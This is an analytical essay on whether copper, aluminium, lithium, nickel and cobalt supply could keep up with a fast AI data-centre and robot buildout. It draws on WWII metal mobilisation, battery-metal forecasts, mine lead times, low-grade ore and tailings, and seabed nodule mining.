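Larger substitutions could move a shortage from one metal to another. Lead was plentiful early in the war, and manufacturers used it in place of tin, zinc and aluminium. The government's lead stockpile then fell from 265,000 short tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about one month's supply. Officials limited most civilian uses of lead to 60% of their 1944 level. Aluminium, one of the metals that lead had replaced, had been in surplus for most of 1944.

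### How much metal the scrap drives supplied

In 1941 the government asked households to give up aluminium pots and pans for defence. According to the historian James Kimble, quoted in Farm Collector magazine, millions of people responded, but the donations then sat in heaps at collection points while officials argued over what to do with them.

The drive did not visibly raise national recycling figures. Recyclers recovered 41,600 tonnes of aluminium from old scrap in 1940, 39,100 in 1941 and 37,800 in 1942. The pots may have kept the total from falling further, but they can't have supplied much of the aluminium used in aircraft. Between 1940 and 1942, aluminium from new scrap rose from 31,300 to 140,000 tonnes because factories were using far more metal.

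Nebraska's drive in the summer of 1942 was better organised. The publisher of the *Omaha World-Herald* planned it, and newspapers and local governments ran it. In three weeks Nebraskans collected about 67,000 short tons of scrap, or more than 100 pounds per person. If all of it had been usable steel, it would have equalled about seven hours of national steel output.

Steel mills needed scrap, and much of it came from industry. In early 1944, offcuts from Pacific shipyards piled up and later kept some Midwestern furnaces from shutting down. The armed forces also sent fired cartridge and artillery cases back to the brass mills, and these shipments more than doubled during 1944. Late that year the shipments became less reliable because fast-moving armies put supplying the front ahead of sending scrap home.

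Recyclers recovered 388,000 tonnes of copper from old scrap in 1943, up from 260,000 in 1939. The 1943 total was only about 5% more than the 371,000 tonnes they had recovered in 1937 without a national campaign.

### Where the extra metal came from

The next table breaks down the growth in American metal supply between 1939 and 1943, in thousands of tonnes. The figures for copper mines and old copper scrap come from USGS's *U.S. Statistics for copper*. Its import total for 1943 is too large to be consistent with the refinery figures and seems to count refined copper twice, so the table uses separate statistics for trade in refined metal.

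| Change from 1939 to 1943 | Copper | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| American mines (copper) or smelters (aluminium) | +330 | +686 |
| Imported ore and unrefined copper | +4 | Included above |
| Imports of refined metal | +350 | +110 |
| Effect of changes in exports | +178 | −73 |
| Old scrap | +128 | −4 |
| **Total supply** | **853 to 1,843** | **163 to 881** |

Nearly all the extra aluminium came from new smelting capacity. A government board had reported in 1939 that the country needed no more, but by mid-1941 the shortage was obvious. Time reported that a federal agency would provide $250 million for new plants, which the government would own and private companies would run. It also reported that the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had agreed, under one contract, to build three smelters with a combined output of 340 million pounds (154,000 tonnes) a year. That was slightly more than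 the whole country had produced in 1939.

Many of the new smelters were in the Pacific Northwest, one of the few regions with spare electricity. The region made no aluminium before 1939 but produced 28% of national output by 1943, according to *The Aluminum Industry* (San Francisco Federal Reserve, Monthly Review, 1957). National production peaked in October 1943, a little over two years after the government began financing smelters.

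The smelters also needed ore, and American miners quickly supplied it. According to *U.S. statistics for bauxite, alumina, and aluminum*, they produced 427,000 tonnes of bauxite in 1939 and 6.3 million in 1943. Output grew nearly fifteenfold, doubling about once a year. By 1943 the country was getting more bauxite than it used, even though imports had only tripled.

This is strong evidence that mining can sometimes keep up with very fast growth, although in this case the ore had already been found. Alcoa had controlled large bauxite deposits in Arkansas since 1909, and miners could usually dig the ore from open pits with power shovels. The wartime expansion therefore avoided most of the time it usually takes to open a mine.

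Copper miners found it harder to raise output. They produced 990,000 tonnes in 1943, only 9% more than the 905,000 they had produced in 1929, before the Depression. About three-quarters of the wartime increase just brought output back to its 1929 level. Some of that recovery came from new pits, such as Morenci in Arizona, which started up in 1942 after about five years of preparation. Companies had mined the deposit there since the nineteenth century.

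American copper mines produced 701,000 tonnes in 1945, 29% less than two years earlier. The CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* attributes the decline to the loss of skilled workers, a lack of machinery and too little ore prepared for mining.

Much of the remaining copper would otherwise have gone to other countries. America's supply, excluding scrap, grew by about 860,000 tonnes between 1939 and 1943, while world output grew by only about 460,000. Unless stocks elsewhere fell, other countries had about 400,000 tonnes less to use.

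The armed forces and allies took roughly 1.5 million tonnes of copper in 1943, estimated from these totals and the 1944 shares. That left about 300,000 tonnes for civilians, who had used about 850,000 in 1939. So the 550,000 tonnes that civilians gave up covered a little over a third of wartime needs, and greater supply covered the rest.

### Higher prices for extra ore, and closed gold mines

Price controls made some poorer ores unprofitable to mine, so from 1 February 1942 the government paid mines a premium on output above a set quota. The premium was 5 cents a pound for copper and 2.75 cents for lead and zinc (Just 1948, *Subsidies for Mine Production*). The copper premium was 41% of the ceiling price, according to *Wartime Non-Ferrous Metals Subsidies*. Manufacturers still paid the ceiling price, and the government avoided paying more for metal that the mines would have produced anyway.

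Quotas covered 3,412 mines by the end of 1944, and premiums cost nearly $82 million that year. Copper mine output rose 14% between 1941 and 1943, then fell 11% in 1944 despite the payments. The premiums probably kept some marginal mines open, but they could not fix the shortage of miners.

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, hoping that their workers and equipment would move to mines producing war metals. The Board could not make the miners take those jobs, and mines of every kind were losing workers to factories that paid better. The Army eventually had to release some soldiers to work in industries short of labour.

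### Using wartime methods for an AI buildout

A government could redirect metal to robots and data centres much faster than anyone could open a mine. The United States stopped car production within a few weeks of entering the war. Building a good rationing system took much longer, and the War Production Board employed more than 22,000 people in early 1943. AI could probably handle most of the paperwork. But simply giving AI projects priority could fail as the early priority ratings did, because every company would have a reason to describe its orders as essential to AI.

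Rationing need not cover every buyer. When the United States revived the Controlled Materials Plan for the Korean War in 1951, it reserved steel, copper and aluminium for defence and left civilian manufacturers to compete for the rest, according to Time. A government could do the same for data centres while they used only a modest share of the metal. Reserving three-quarters of the copper for them would require much more coercion, and most voters would probably accept such coercion less readily for data centres than they did for a war.

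Mines have somewhat less spare capacity today than they did before the war. American copper mines produced 27% less in 1939 than in 1929, while the world's copper mines now run about 20% below capacity. American ore was also richer during the war, at about 1% copper, at least twice the average at American mines now. A shortage of miners held back wartime output. Capable robots could ease such a shortage today, and robot factories could make more mining machinery, but the robots would still have to strip away rock or dig tunnels to reach new ore.

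More metal would also be of limited use without enough factories to shape it. In late 1944 the United States had plenty of aluminium ingots but too little sheet, because the rolling mills had cut production and released workers when orders fell. The armed forces also ran short of communications wire because the wire mills could not keep up, even though the supply of copper roughly matched demand.

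The war effort was in one important respect easier to supply than a buildout that keeps doubling, because its demand stopped growing. Munitions output levelled off around the end of 1943, and during 1944 the government shut about half of the country's aluminium smelting capacity. If data centres already used 30% of the world's copper and their use was still doubling every year, they would reach the American military's wartime share of 77% in another 1.4 years. Even with wartime compulsion applied to the whole world's copper, reallocation could therefore meet their demand for only about that much longer.

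## Battery metals: forecast shortages and what supply did

Once data centres and robots have taken all the metal that other buyers can give up, any more has to come from mines. Electric cars have already put mines under this kind of pressure in peacetime. Carmakers used more than seven times as much battery capacity in 2025 as in 2020, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Analysts had warned for years that lithium, nickel or cobalt would run short, and their forecasts can now be checked against what mines produced.

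### The warnings of 2018 to 2021

The earliest warnings were about cobalt. Most electric car batteries then had cobalt in the cathode, the electrode that takes in lithium as the battery discharges. By May 2018 the London price had risen more than 270% since the start of 2016, and the research firm BNEF warned of a possible "major cobalt shortage" if mines did not expand as planned (Mining Weekly's *Threat of cobalt supply shock is top risk for electric vehicles*). The bank UBS put world demand at about 100,000 tonnes in 2017 and expected it to grow by at least 90,000 tonnes by 2025. Another firm, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, thought a deficit could begin as soon as 2022 (Engineering News' *Electric vehicles seen driving cobalt crunch by mid-2020s*).

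Others expected worse. In *Cobalt – a potential bottleneck in the transition to electric mobility* (2018), the European Commission's research centre expected cobalt demand to exceed supply as early as 2020. Industry representatives cited in *More Than a Pretty Color*, a US trade commission article, thought demand could rise elevenfold between 2017 and 2025.

In 2021 the IEA extended the warning to other metals in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (Michaels, 2021). If the world met its climate goals, clean energy would need 42 times as much lithium in 2040 as in 2020, 21 times as much cobalt and 19 times as much nickel. Existing mines and those under construction would meet only half of the lithium and cobalt needs in 2030, and 80% of the copper needs (Axios, *The supply crunch that could slow the climate fight*, 2021). For the next few years, the IEA expected plenty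 of lithium but thought supplies of battery-grade nickel might be tight.

### Lithium and nickel after 2021

The short-term expectations for lithium and nickel were the reverse of what happened. Lithium became extremely expensive in 2022, while the world has produced more nickel than it used every year since. The prices below come from the USGS summaries *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) and *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026).

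| Average price per tonne | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium carbonate, US | $11,700 | $63,700 | $39,000 | $11,800 | $9,000 |
| Nickel, London | $18,500 | $25,800 | $21,500 | $16,800 | $15,000 |
| Cobalt, London | $51,000 | $64,000 | $34,000 | $26,000 | $33,000 |

About two years of very high lithium prices paid for new mines and expansions, and output kept rising after the price collapsed. Mines outside the United States produced about 290,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, 31% more than in 2024, while consumption rose 20%, to 263,000 tonnes. China supplied nearly a third of the extra output, and two new operations raised Mali's output from 770 tonnes to 9,400 in one year. The IEA describes a similar cycle a few years earlier, when a price surge between 2015 and 2017 led to a wave of investment and then a slump.

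Nickel supply depended on Indonesia, whose ore is mostly laterite, a weathered tropical rock that is hard to turn into battery-grade metal. One method is high-pressure acid leaching, which dissolves the nickel and cobalt out of the ore with hot sulphuric acid. In 2021 the IEA doubted that new leaching plants would open on schedule, because earlier ones had run late and over budget. Chinese companies had nonetheless committed about $30 billion to Indonesian nickel.

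By 2025 Indonesia was mining two-thirds of the world's nickel, 2.6 million of 3.9 million tonnes. The world surplus grew from 98,500 tonnes in 2022 to 182,000 in 2024, and reached 189,000 in the first nine months of 2025 alone. Low prices then shut mines elsewhere, and Australian output fell by more than half in 2025.

### Cobalt and the batteries that do without it

Cobalt demand reached 276,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). The increase since 2017 was nearly twice what UBS had thought necessary, though far short of an elevenfold rise. Supply still outpaced demand, and by February 2025 the price of cobalt hydroxide, the form in which Congo exports most of its cobalt, was at or below the cost of production.

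Nearly all the growth in cobalt supply came from Congo, which produced 63,000 tonnes in 2015 and 220,000 in 2024, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute. The country's largest cobalt mine, Kisanfu, opened in 2023 and produced more than 80,000 tonnes in 2025. Cobalt is mainly a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so miners who expanded for those metals also supplied more cobalt.

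Carmakers also found a way to use less nickel and cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes replace both with iron and phosphate, though they still need lithium. They are cheaper and less prone to catch fire, but they store less energy per kilogram, so a car needs a heavier battery to travel the same distance. Carmakers have made up part of the difference by building the cells directly into the battery pack or the car's chassis, which leaves room for more cells (Digital Today).

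LFP had nearly half of the world market for electric-car batteries in 2024, according to IEA figures in Argus Media's *Global battery demand rises close to 1TWh in 2024*. InsideEVs reported that more than 80% of electric cars sold in China between January and November 2025 used LFP. Its share is over 90% in grid storage, where weight hardly matters (Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*).

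Carmakers' use of LFP batteries, which contain no cobalt, kept cobalt demand well below what it would have been. Electric cars used about 113,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025. If half of their battery capacity was LFP, using cobalt batteries throughout would have required roughly another 113,000 tonnes, or 41% of the world's total cobalt demand that year. But the switch to LFP created a new dependence on China, which makes nearly all LFP batteries.

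### How Congo ended the glut

The Congolese government taxes cobalt exports according to their market price, so the glut cost it revenue. It banned all cobalt exports on 22 February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The quotas allow up to 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, including a strategic reserve. That is 42% of the 230,000 tonnes that Ewing estimates Congo mined in 2025. Cobalt hydroxide prices rose by more than 300% that year, and cobalt metal prices rose by 130%.

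World mine output of cobalt hardly changed. Congo's miners kept mining copper, and many stored the cobalt that came with it. The Cobalt Institute estimates that 183,000 tonnes were available to the world market in 2025, about 93,000 less than demand, so buyers must have drawn heavily on their stocks.

The IEA now projects that mines will supply over 25% less cobalt than the world needs in 2035. A year earlier, it had put the gap at just over 15%. Another mine in Congo would not help while the quotas last. Indonesia could supply more. S&P Global expects it to produce 37% of the world's cobalt by 2030, but its government plans to cut nickel ore output. Indonesia's acid-leaching plants also need sulphur, and three-quarters of the country's sulphur supply comes from the Middle East through the Strait of Hormuz.

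Lithium prices recovered too, more than doubling in 2025 and early 2026 as demand for grid batteries grew. The slump had led lithium companies to cut their spending by around 40% in 2025, according to the IEA, but projects begun earlier are still adding supply. Mining Technology expects Argentina's output to rise 42.5% in 2026, largely from three sites that opened between December 2024 and September 2025.

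### What the 18-year average measures

New supply arrived within a few years of the price rises, although analysts often say that a mine takes nearly 18 years to develop. Manalo (2024) of S&P Global found an average of 17.9 years from discovery to production in a small sample of mines that opened between 2020 and 2023. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), an S&P study supported by the American mining industry's association, breaks down development times for 127 mines that opened from 2002 onwards.

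| Average years | All 127 mines | Copper | Nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Decision to build | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| **Total** | **15.7** | **16.2** | **17.5** |

Permitting has no row of its own because companies apply for permits both during the studies and while deciding whether to build. Manalo (2023) put permitting at seven to ten years in the United States but about two in Australia and Canada. He attributed the longer average for recent mines partly to slower exploration, studies and permitting, and partly to a longer wait for money and construction permits once the studies were complete.

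Construction takes little more than two years, so a company that has already found and studied a deposit can open a mine in about four years if it can get the permits and the money. None of the 127 mines opened less than six years after discovery, so the deposits used by the new lithium and cobalt mines of 2023 and 2024 were almost certainly known before prices rose in 2021.

Expansions and restarts avoid most of the delay, but the averages leave them out. Manalo also excluded some satellite mines, which use the roads and processing plants of an older mine nearby. Expansions of existing mines make up 48% of the new copper supply in S&P Global's list of projects. In October 2018, when worries about a cobalt shortage were at their height, an analyst at Fastmarkets expected three projects in Congo to increase output over the next year or two: a restarted mine, an expanding mine and a new plant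 to process old mine waste.

The table separates the time needed to open a mine from the time needed to raise output afterwards.

| Project | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle, nickel and copper, Michigan | Discovery to opening in 2014 | 12 years |
| Bystrinskoye, copper, Russia | Discovery in 1986 to opening in 2018 | 32 years |
| Resolution, copper, Arizona | Discovery in 1995 to possible opening in the mid-2030s | About 40 years |
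| Kisanfu, cobalt and copper, Congo | Opening in 2023 to over 80,000 tonnes of cobalt a year | 2 years |
| Indonesian acid-leaching plants | First output in 2021 to about 39,000 tonnes of cobalt a year | 4 years |

Some of the slow mines were delayed mostly by a lack of money. Bystrinskoye's owners finished their feasibility study in 2011 but had trouble securing funds. Partly for the same reason, the Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines didn't open until 2022, 12 years after its studies ended. A rich buyer could have shortened both delays. Money would help less at Resolution, which Native American tribes oppose because the site is sacred to them. In Ecuador, local protests led the government to revoke the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence in October 2025, four months after issuing it.

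Counting only mines that opened makes the average too short, because it leaves out projects that are still delayed. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines, but nearly 30 years for 29 others that had completed feasibility studies and not yet opened. The three American mines in the earlier sample took 13 years on average. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues added ten unopened mines, the American average rose to almost 29 years, even though they optimistically assumed that projects without a start date would open in 2030.

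The claim that lead times have grown fivefold since the 1990s is less reliable. Manalo's 2026 sample includes only deposits found in 1990 or later, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s took nine years at most, which guaranteed a low average for that decade. His earlier finding that lead times rose from 12.7 years for mines opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those opened in 2020–2023 is less affected by this problem.

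### What a forecast gap means

A projected gap is the demand analysts expect minus the supply they expect from existing and planned mines and from scrap. S&P projects that copper demand will reach 42 million tonnes in 2040, while supply will be 32 million, with 22 million from mines and 10 million from old scrap. The gap is 10 million tonnes, or 24% of demand.

S&P counts 90–100% of the planned output of mining projects whose owners have committed to them, 65% for "probable" projects and 40% for "possible" ones. It also expects today's mines to produce 6.8 million tonnes less by 2040 unless their owners invest in expansions. Small changes in these assumptions can change the projected gap substantially. The IEA cut its projected copper gap for 2035 from around 30% to 25% in one year, mainly because projects in Congo and Zambia had advanced.

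Nobody can use copper that does not exist, so the gap has to close. The price rises until buyers want less and producers supply more. If D is projected demand and S is projected supply, both at the starting price P0, the price that balances them is

**P = P0 × (D / S)^(1 / (e_d + e_s)),**

where e_d is the price elasticity of demand and e_s the equivalent for supply. Suppose both are 0.3, which seems plausible over 15 years. Copper then becomes 57% more expensive, and the market settles at about 36.7 million tonnes. Buyers give up about 5 million tonnes and producers add nearly as much.

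Producers have projects that need a higher price to be profitable. S&P calculated that only about 60% of planned new copper capacity would be profitable at the 2025 average of $9,500 a tonne, and copper now costs around $12,000. But if the same gap opened within a year or two, supply would hardly respond. With supply elasticity (e_s) at zero and demand elasticity (e_d) at 0.2, the price would almost quadruple.

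The world can also have enough ore but too few mines. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Future Demand for Electricity Generation Materials Under Different Climate Mitigation Scenarios*, estimated how much of 15 materials the world would need to build power stations, wind farms and solar farms between 2020 and 2050. Reserves were sufficient in all 75 scenarios they studied that limit global warming to about 2°C or less. However, yearly production of some materials, including neodymium, dysprosium and tellurium, might have to grow considerably, according to the paper's abstract (reprinted by thinc.blog, 2023). A strong push for clean power would take three times as much dysprosium as the world then produced, although reserves held more than 12 times the amount needed (infonews.ca).

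Their estimates leave out electric cars and batteries, so they understate total demand. Slow supply can be costly even when there is enough ore. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that limited supplies of materials could raise electricity prices by 14% to 41% worldwide, compared with a scenario without such limits (PNNL, 2024).

### Could mines keep up with an AI buildout?

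Electric-car battery capacity grew sevenfold in five years, doubling about every 1.8 years. The next table shows how much demand would grow while a company built a mine, using the average times for the 127 mines.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth during construction (2.3 years) | Growth including the decision to build (3.8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly data-centre construction, 2020–2025 | 3.3 years | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
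| Electric-car batteries, 2020–2025 | 1.8 years | 2.4 times | 4.4 times |
| A buildout that doubles yearly | 1 year | 4.9 times | 14 times |
| Humanoid robots at their recent pace | 6 months | 24 times | 190 times |

Data centres have been growing more slowly than batteries did, so the battery record suggests that supply could keep up with them at their present pace. A buildout that doubled every year would be much harder to supply. Mining companies would have to start building for 14 times the present demand, and few would risk that without guaranteed sales. AI companies could offer such guarantees, but miners would probably insist on long contracts, because lithium producers who expanded during the last boom saw prices fall by 86% in three years.

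AI companies could pay high prices for metal, though it is not an especially small part of their costs. Copper makes up 3–4% of the cost of a data centre by S&P's figures, and the metals and other minerals in an electric car's battery make up about 3% of the car's price. But carmakers sell to households that compare prices, which gave them a strong reason to adopt LFP batteries. Robot owners would have less reason to wait for cheaper metal. High bids would help finance mines like Bystrinskoye sooner, but they would not get an export quota lifted.

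Robots' batteries would add little to demand for a long time. If each humanoid carried a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, ten million of them would need less than 2% of the battery capacity that went into electric cars in 2025. A billion a year would need about 1.7 times that electric-car total, but most of those batteries could be lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains no cobalt or nickel.

The size of the copper market is a bigger obstacle. Lithium producers raised output 31% in 2025 by adding 68,000 tonnes. Copper miners would have to add about 7 million tonnes for the same percentage increase, roughly as much as their yearly output has grown since 2010.

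## Mine waste, low-grade ore and seabed nodules

Some of the extra copper could come from sources that are already known. Mining companies have left a great deal of copper in the ground because the ore is too poor, and have dumped more in waste heaps. Nodules rich in nickel, cobalt and copper also lie loose on the floor of the Pacific. If robots and AI made these sources cheap to work, they might supply a buildout with metal sooner than ordinary new mines would.

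### What it costs to halve the ore grade

A tonne of copper ore at a grade of 0.5% contains 5 kg of copper. At 0.25% it contains 2.5 kg, so a mine has to dig up and grind twice as much ore for the same metal. The tonnes of ore needed for one tonne of copper are

**ore = 1 / (G × R),**

where G is the grade and R is the share of the copper that the plant recovers. If R is 87%, a tonne of copper takes 230 tonnes of ore at 0.5% and 460 tonnes at 0.25%, plus whatever waste rock lies on top.

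Smelting and refining take the same energy whatever the ore's original grade, because the mill turns both ores into a concentrate with about 30% copper. *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) collected earlier estimates of the energy used at each stage. The table uses those from eight mines run by the American company Freeport-McMoRan.

| Megajoules (MJ) per kg of copper | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
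|---|---|---|
| Mining | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grinding | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| Flotation, regrinding, tailings disposal | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| **Total** | **49–58** | **80–99** |

If we use the middle of the grinding range, these figures fit the formula E = 18/G + 17, where E is the energy in MJ per kilogram of copper and G is the ore grade in percent. Halving the grade from 0.5% to 0.25% raises the total by 36 MJ per kilogram, or about two-thirds. If energy costs $100 per megawatt-hour, that adds $1,000 to the cost of a tonne of copper, which sells for about $12,000. The 35,000 tonnes of copper in a one-gigawatt data centre would take about 0.9 terawatt-hours to produce from 0.25% ore, roughly what the data centre would use in five weeks.

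Other studies disagree about how steeply energy use rises as ore grade falls. Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, compared 34 metals and found that energy use varied with grade to the power of −0.60, so halving the grade multiplies energy use by only 1.5. But this figure comes from comparing metals as different as iron and gold, so it is a poor guide to how energy use changes as the grade of one metal's ore falls. They also plotted a line for copper alone, using another study's data, with an exponent of −0.857, which gives a factor of 1.8.

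Koppelaar and Koppelaar's own result is much steeper. They gathered 191 records from 28 copper operations and fitted several equations. The best one for mines with mills was

**ln E = a + c × D + b / G,**

where D is the depth of the mine and a, b and c are constants. For a surface mine 300 metres deep, it gives 52 MJ per kilogram at 0.5%, 95 at 0.4% and 255 at 0.3%. Extended to 0.25%, it gives about 560, nearly eleven times the figure for 0.5%.

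That extension probably gives far too high a figure. The low-grade mines that Koppelaar and Koppelaar single out were working ore close to 0.5%, so there is little data to support the equation below that grade. One of them, Bingham Canyon in Utah, is also 900 metres deep, which makes it harder to separate the effects of grade and depth. The Highland Valley mine in Canada was processing ore at 0.30% in 2012, according to the International Copper Association. At 255 MJ per kilogram and $100 per megawatt-hour, its energy would have cost about $7,000 per tonne of copper, most of what copper sold for in those years.

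Energy use could still rise more steeply as ore grade falls if the poorer ore has finer grains. One life-cycle study that Koppelaar and Koppelaar cite estimated 131 MJ per kilogram for 0.5% ore ground to 75 micrometres, including the energy needed to make the mine's supplies. For 0.25% ore ground to 5 micrometres, it estimated 474 MJ, 3.6 times as much. Koppelaar and Koppelaar did not include grind size in their equations, so their result can't show whether finer grinding explains the steep curve.

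AI companies could afford even a tripling. AME Group, a consultancy, reports that energy made up 20% of Freeport's mine-site operating costs in 2016. The average grade of copper ore fell from about 2% to 0.8% during the twentieth century, yet the inflation-adjusted American copper price also fell, from around $8,000 a tonne to a low of $2,350 in 1999. Better separation methods and bigger machines more than made up for the poorer ore.

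Mill capacity limits how quickly low-grade ore could supply a fast buildout. If a mine's mill is already full, switching to ore of half the grade would halve its copper output. To get more copper from poor ore, the company has to build more mills, which probably takes about as long as building them at a new mine. But it doesn't have to search for a deposit, since poor ore often surrounds the richer ore in an existing pit. Sorting ore with sensors to remove barren rock before it reaches the mill could help sooner. If sorting removed 30% of the rock and only 5% of the copper, the same mill could produce 36% more copper.

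### The barrier near 0.1%

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that this gradual worsening would end abruptly. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, mostly compounds with sulphur. A mill can grind the rock until grains of these minerals come loose, then float them off. In ordinary rock, scattered copper atoms replace other atoms in the crystals of common silicate minerals. Grinding cannot free them, so a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically.

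Skinner thought that little copper lay between these two conditions. He called the gap the mineralogical barrier, and for copper it is thought to lie near a grade of 0.1%. Crossing it is estimated to multiply energy use by 100 to 1,000. The formula above gives 197 MJ per kilogram of copper at 0.1%, or about $5,500 of energy per tonne. A hundredfold increase would bring that to $550,000 per tonne, about 45 times today's copper price.

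The barrier is a hypothesis about how copper is distributed in the Earth's crust. Geologists have too few measurements of rock with a copper content between that of ore and ordinary granite to be sure how sharp the barrier is. It would not apply to iron or aluminium, which are main ingredients of common minerals.

The barrier is also a long way off at present rates. USGS puts identified copper resources at about 2.1 billion tonnes, or some 90 years of mining at the 2025 rate. If mine output doubled every year, that amount would last about six years. A small robot industry can therefore ignore the barrier, but an economy that kept doubling would soon have to replace copper with aluminium.

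### Copper in old dumps and tailings

Mines leave copper in two main kinds of waste. Dumps are heaps of broken rock that was too poor to mill. Tailings are the wet, finely ground sand that a mill discards after removing most of the copper. If mills recover 85–90% of the copper in their ore, they discard 2 to 3.5 million tonnes of copper a year in tailings, two or three times what data centres use.

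Miners leach copper from dumps by trickling weak sulphuric acid through the heap for months or years. They collect the liquid at the bottom, transfer the copper into a cleaner solution and use an electric current to plate it out as nearly pure metal. According to Koppelaar and Koppelaar, surface mines that leached used 14.5 MJ per kilogram of copper on average to get it into solution. Transferring and plating the copper takes about 13 MJ more. The total is roughly half the energy needed to mill and smelt 0.5% ore.

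They found no significant link between ore grade and energy use at leaching mines. This would make leaching well suited to low-grade ore, but their figures leave out the energy used to make the acid and other supplies. The life-cycle study, which includes that energy, found that leaching 0.25% ore took about 80% more energy than leaching 0.5% ore.

Freeport has the largest project of this kind. It estimates that its old leach heaps still hold about 17 million tonnes of copper that ordinary leaching failed to recover. To extract some of it, the company covers heaps to keep them warm, drills into them to deliver acid to dry spots and uses data analysis to decide where the acid should go. Freeport reported about 65,000 tonnes of extra copper from this work in 2023 and 97,000 in 2024, and is aiming for around 360,000 a year by 2030.

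It could move quickly because the heaps, ponds and plating plants were already there. The 2024 output would supply nearly three one-gigawatt data centres, but was only about 0.6% of the copper in the heaps. Much of the rest is in chalcopyrite, the most common copper mineral, which dissolves very slowly because a film forms on its surface and keeps the acid out.

Tailings projects tend to be smaller. In Chile, Minera Valle Central reprocesses waste from El Teniente, a huge underground mine, and produced about 29,000 tonnes of copper in 2024. It takes fresh tailings from the mine's mill and uses water jets to wash old ones out of a disused dam. Its plant regrinds the tailings and floats them again instead of leaching them, recovering roughly a fifth of the copper in the fresh tailings and a third of the copper in the old ones. The company signed a contract for the old dam in 2014 and was processing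 the old tailings by the end of 2015.

Miners have already dug this material up, and mills have already crushed and ground the tailings. For 0.25% ore, those steps account for almost nine-tenths of the energy used before smelting. The remaining steps are difficult. Tailings still contain copper that the first mill couldn't separate, often because the grains were too fine or still encased in rock. The operator has to take samples across the dam, test a separation process on the samples and find somewhere safe to put the sand afterwards.

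Waste seems to be the quickest of these sources to start, but its output is modest. Projects take two or three years where the plant or the contract is already in place. If Freeport reached its 2030 target, it would add about a third of the copper that data centres used in 2025. If data centres doubled their use every year, they would absorb that addition in less than six months. Dump leaching also needs acid, which became scarce in 2026.

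### Nodules on the Pacific seabed

The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is a stretch of deep seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. Much of it is covered in potato-sized nodules, which formed over millions of years as metals settled out of seawater. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining in international waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, estimated in a 2010 study that the zone holds about 21 billion tonnes of nodules.

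The table compares the metal in the nodules with world mine output or, for cobalt, with demand. The last column assumes that ships collect 100 million tonnes of nodules a year and that refineries recover everything in them.

| Metal | In the zone (million tonnes) | Share of nodule | Years of world supply | Yearly metal from 100 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 230 | 1.1% | 10 | 1.1 million tonnes (5% of world output) |
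| Nickel | 270 | 1.3% | 69 | 1.3 million (33%) |
| Cobalt | 50 | 0.24% | 180 | 0.24 million (86% of demand) |
| Manganese | 5,950 | 28% | 300 | 28 million (140%) |

The nodules contain about twice as much copper per tonne as typical ore on land. Collecting enough of them to supply today's data centres with copper would also nearly double the world's cobalt supply and more than double its manganese supply. Prices for both would collapse, so copper sales would have to cover much of the operation's cost. Nodules would help much more with a shortage of nickel or cobalt, but battery makers have already found ways to do without either.

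A collecting vehicle drives along the seabed, 4 to 6 km down, and lifts the nodules with jets of water, without drilling or blasting. A pipe carries them up to a ship, which separates them from the mud and water and pumps the waste back into the sea. In 2022 The Metals Company (TMC), based in Canada, and the offshore contractor Allseas tested such a system. The vehicle picked up about 4,500 tonnes, and more than 3,000 tonnes reached the ship, at up to 86 tonnes an hour. At that rate, a ship working all year would collect about 750,000 tonnes, so collecting 100 million tonnes a year would take more than 130 ships. Commercial systems would be larger, but they do not exist yet.

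Refining capacity is also missing. Nodules need their own combination of smelting and chemical treatment, and no commercial plant has processed them. Pacific Metals, a Japanese nickel producer, has smelted a sample of about 2,000 tonnes for TMC and discussed treating 1.3 million tonnes a year in its existing furnaces. That would yield at most 14,000 tonnes of copper a year, less than half what a one-gigawatt data centre needs.

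### Permits and damage

The United States never joined the UN convention and issues its own permits through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under a 1980 law. In January 2026, a NOAA rule let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. TMC applied that month for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application*. NOAA found the application complete in April, but WorkBoat notes that this is not an approval.

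TMC at first expected the process to end by March 2027, after certification and an environmental impact statement, according to Mining Connection. By November it expected a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The agency had not announced one by early December. A mid-December decision would come less than a year after the application, whereas permits for a mine on American soil usually take seven to ten years, which suggests that a determined government can remove much of that delay.

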